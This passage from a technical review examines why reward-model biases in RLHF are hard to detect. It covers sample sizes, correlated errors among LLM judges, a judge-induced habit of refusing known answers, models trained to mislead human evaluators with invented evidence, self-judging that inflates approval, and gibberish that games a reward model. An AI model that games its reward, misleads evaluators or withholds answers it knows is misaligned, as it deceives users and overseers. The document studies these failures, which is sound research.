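n = ((z₁ + z₂) / d)²

Here d is the average effect divided by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. z₁ depends on the significance threshold (1.96 for the usual 5%), and z₂ on the chance of detecting a real effect (0.84 for 80%). Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 780 pairs. If a developer tests 10,000 candidates with a Bonferroni correction, z₁ rises to 4.56 and each candidate needs about 2,900 pairs. The 29 million pairs would cost about $70,000 at the price Reber and colleagues paid for rewriting. Dropping weak candidates after a few pairs would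 cut the cost, but would also miss some real biases by chance.

A feature's rarity matters when researchers have to rely on natural responses, either because nobody has named the feature or because no rewriter can produce it. If a feature appears in 1 of 1,000 responses, researchers need about 780,000 responses to find 780 that have it. Those 780 are enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations of the reward, because there are so many responses without the feature that their average reward can be estimated almost exactly.

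Averaging over all prompts also dilutes an effect that exists only for some of them. Suppose a feature raises the reward by a full standard deviation for 1% of prompts and does nothing elsewhere. The average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, which takes nearly 80,000 pairs to detect. If a developer splits the prompts into 100 topics and one of them matches the affected 1%, testing each topic separately takes only 19 pairs per topic, or 1,900 altogether, even after correcting for 100 tests.

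*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows how narrow a damaging bias can be. Yue and Vance trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An LLM judge without an answer key estimated the probability that each answer was correct. An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" half a point. In the strictest setting, the judge accepted only answers to which it gave a probability above 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it put at 0.96.

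The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of new questions about former capitals that it had answered correctly before training. It still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the grader's verdicts on those twelve answers. With a grader about as lenient overall as the answer key, Llama refused to answer 5% of the questions about former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. The twelve answers are 1.6% of the training set, so changing their verdicts could move the grader's accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

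The loss doesn't show up in the usual totals either. Per 100 new questions, models trained with the judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally strict random rejections. Counting the judge's rejections separately for each kind of question would expose the problem, but few people would think to make former capitals a category. The experiments cover only short factual answers, and one attempt to find the same effect in a refusal task was inconclusive.

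### Features that the evaluators also like

The automated search by Wang and colleagues discards features that its LLM judge favors, so it mistakes a spurious feature for a real improvement if the judge is also biased toward it. A larger sample makes this mistake more certain. Comparing a reward model with human annotators has the same weakness if the annotators share the bias.

A second judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench. If two such judges are each wrong 10% of the time, they are both wrong on 4.8% of items, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The second judge would miss almost half of the first one's errors. A leading model and an open-weight model shared fewer errors than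 two models from the same group, so a panel that includes both should catch more errors.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that LLM judges share errors even with a different kind of automatic grader, though it covers only two such graders. Some of these apparent errors may reflect doubtful human labels. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an ensemble can't by itself filter out errors that all its members endorse. In Yue and Vance's experiment, models trained on a majority vote of five judges still lost at least 85% of the former capitals they knew.

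The best-known study of a weakness shared by evaluators and reward models is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained language models to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers, and to write short programs. One reward model for the story questions learned from judgements of similar arguments, and another from Chatbot Arena votes. Programs earned reward by passing two simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

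| | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Human judgements that were wrong, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators reported that the trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. An internal probe had detected a deliberately planted fault almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on these models.

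In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the story results. They found that the training code had cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to 482, which left too little text to determine the answer in 86 to 88% of cases. The reward models were given none of the story text, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

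With the full stories restored and a newer Llama model, training against the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When the researchers cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking didn't return, so the original result must have depended on more than the cut stories. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, but doubt that these figures show how often this happens in ordinary training. The original experiment is still a useful example of what can happen when a reward model can't check the truth.

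*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar effect with LLM judges. A 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained on those judgments. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers it approved became shorter on average, so length bias can't explain the result.

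Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. A panel that required three families to agree accepted 55% of them, up from 44%. When Zhou trained the model against the whole panel, a fourth judge not used in the training accepted 85% of the wrong answers instead of 56%.

When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before making the comparison. This works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answer is easy to compare. It doesn't work for judging how good a poem is or whether the user deserves a compliment, because the judge can't work out a correct answer in advance. The gap between approval and accuracy was also much smaller, about 9 to 13 points, when the model could reason normally.

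### Features that belong to a good answer

Some features are valuable, but a reward model scores them too highly. If a traveller asks about taxis to the airport, "about 35 euros" is more useful than "not very expensive". Suppose including the price is worth 0.5 points to people, but the reward model gives it 0.8. No rewrite can isolate the excess 0.3 points, because removing the price also removes useful information.

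People prefer the answer with the figure and the reward model scores it higher, so comparing only which version ranks higher reveals no error. But by the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose that answer 62% of the time, while the reward model predicts 69%. Detecting this difference takes about 380 human comparisons, and a test with 100 would detect it only about a third of the time. The calculation also assumes that the reward model's scores are on the right scale for everything else.

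The automated searches mostly leave out features that are part of the content, because they favour features that are easy to edit. Wang et al. discouraged their language model from proposing features that require major changes to a response. He et al. told their explainer to describe behaviours that a small edit could add or remove. These restrictions do make the rewriting tests more reliable.

### Features without a short description

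A rewriting test needs an instruction, and some features may be impossible to describe in one. The clearest example comes from *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which attacked the same Skywork model that rewards triple spaces. A language model wrote text, a fixed rule swapped each token for another, and the reward model scored the resulting nonsense. Through training, the language model learned to write whatever would score highest after the swap.

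The resulting gibberish averaged 43.8 points, compared with 17.5 for answers written by GPT-5. All 800 test strings scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Strings of random tokens averaged −3.4, so nonsense doesn't score highly in general. The high-scoring strings contain repeated fragments and words from several languages, but it isn't clear from this which property produces the high scores.

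Similar features could go unnoticed in readable text, as in the earlier example of 100 weak habits of phrasing. An adversarial search can find examples of such a fault, but it doesn't provide the description a researcher needs to recognise the fault in new responses.

### Features that optimisation has to reach

A feature is hard to find before training if no sampled response contains it, as Wang and colleagues' planted-feature test suggested. Whether a policy will find the feature during training depends partly on how unlikely the policy is to produce it at the start.

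A policy trained with a KL penalty probably wouldn't learn to produce the gibberish. The gibberish scores about 26 points higher than the GPT-5 answers, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by exp(263). That would offset about 38 tokens that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, but the strings could be up to 2,048 tokens long. Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty for their attack.

A policy can reach other features in small steps. Suppose 1% of its responses initially contain a compliment, 1% of those contain a second, 1% of those contain a third, and none contain more than three. Three compliments then appear in one response in a million, and an auditor who reads 10,000 responses has a 1% chance of seeing one. If each compliment adds 0.5 points to the reward, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 writes three compliments in 41% of its responses. Reinforcement learning can first make single compliments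 common, which makes double ones less rare, so it doesn't have to find a triple compliment by luck.

The auditor would see about 100 single compliments in the original sample and could test those. If the reward rose only at the third compliment, the sample would show no sign of it, but the policy would also gain no reward from the first two, so nothing would lead it to the third. If the reward rose with each compliment, sampling at intervals during training would catch the increase, provided someone recognised the compliments as a fault. The theorem by Lamparth and colleagues implies that scores on a fixed audit set can't rule out such a fault.

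### Recovering quality without naming the bias

When nobody has named the bias, Ng and colleagues' approach relies on the properties that influence every annotator. Their theorem concerns *identifiability*, meaning that unlimited data would determine these properties uniquely, up to a reversible transformation. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of hidden properties of the response, and that the responses and the annotators' weights vary enough.

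For example, one annotator might respond to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and flattery. A method could in principle recover accuracy and clarity and train a reward model on those alone. The developer wouldn't learn from this that the method had left out length and flattery.

The proof assumes that no spurious property influences every annotator and that every annotator cares about every genuine component of quality. Adding annotators makes the first assumption more likely to hold but the second less likely. For example, if each annotator independently has a 90% chance of falling for a confident tone and a 95% chance of caring about accuracy, then with ten annotators there is about a 35% chance that all of them fall for the tone and a 60% chance that all of them care about accuracy.

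| Annotators | All fall for the tone | All care about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% |

Using 50 annotators would almost certainly exclude the tone, but also accuracy. Adding annotators also does less to exclude the tone if they are LLM judges with correlated errors.

When the spurious attribute is known, the method from Ng and colleagues needs data with at least two different values of it. But they count a property as free of bias only if it is statistically independent of the attribute. In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, the longer answer was usually more accurate, so their definition would discard accuracy along with length. On artificial data built to fit the theory for a known attribute, the properties their method recovered matched the true ones fairly well, with an R² of 0.83.

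### Whether an undetected feature does harm

A feature that nobody can detect might do little harm, since people would eventually notice if it made answers much worse. One of Yue and Vance's experiments partly supports this. They built a grader that accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary code computed from the question and answer, so its errors had no pattern. After training, the grader accepted 83 to 85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35 to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The model had memorised individual errors, which didn't help it on new questions.

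However, a policy can learn patterns that people can't describe, as the gibberish shows. Many small features can also add up. Suppose 100 independent features each appear in half of all responses and each adds 0.1 standard deviations of reward. Together they account for a quarter of the variance in reward, and suppose quality accounts for the rest. Best-of-64 then raises the reward by about 2.3 standard deviations, of which 0.6 comes from the spurious features, but the share of responses with any given feature rises only from 50% to about 56%.

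In this example the harm is modest, because the chosen responses still gain 87% as much quality as they would if the reward measured quality alone. The harm would be greater if the features also made the answers worse.

Factual errors are a stronger objection. Readers notice padding because it wastes their time, but a wrong date looks just like a right one. If an assistant gives 100 million answers a day and a bias adds a false detail to one in 10,000, the assistant makes 10,000 false statements a day. A random sample of 1,000 answers would have only about a 10% chance of containing one.

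LLM judges can miss these errors because, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports, they mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves. In the search by Wang and colleagues, the judge usually flagged invented details, but those details concerned events that had never happened. A slightly wrong figure in an answer about a real event would be harder to catch.

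Refusals can also hide harm, because "I don't know" looks honest. When Yue and Vance prevented the trained Llama model from using that phrase, it correctly named 94% of the former capitals it had refused to name.
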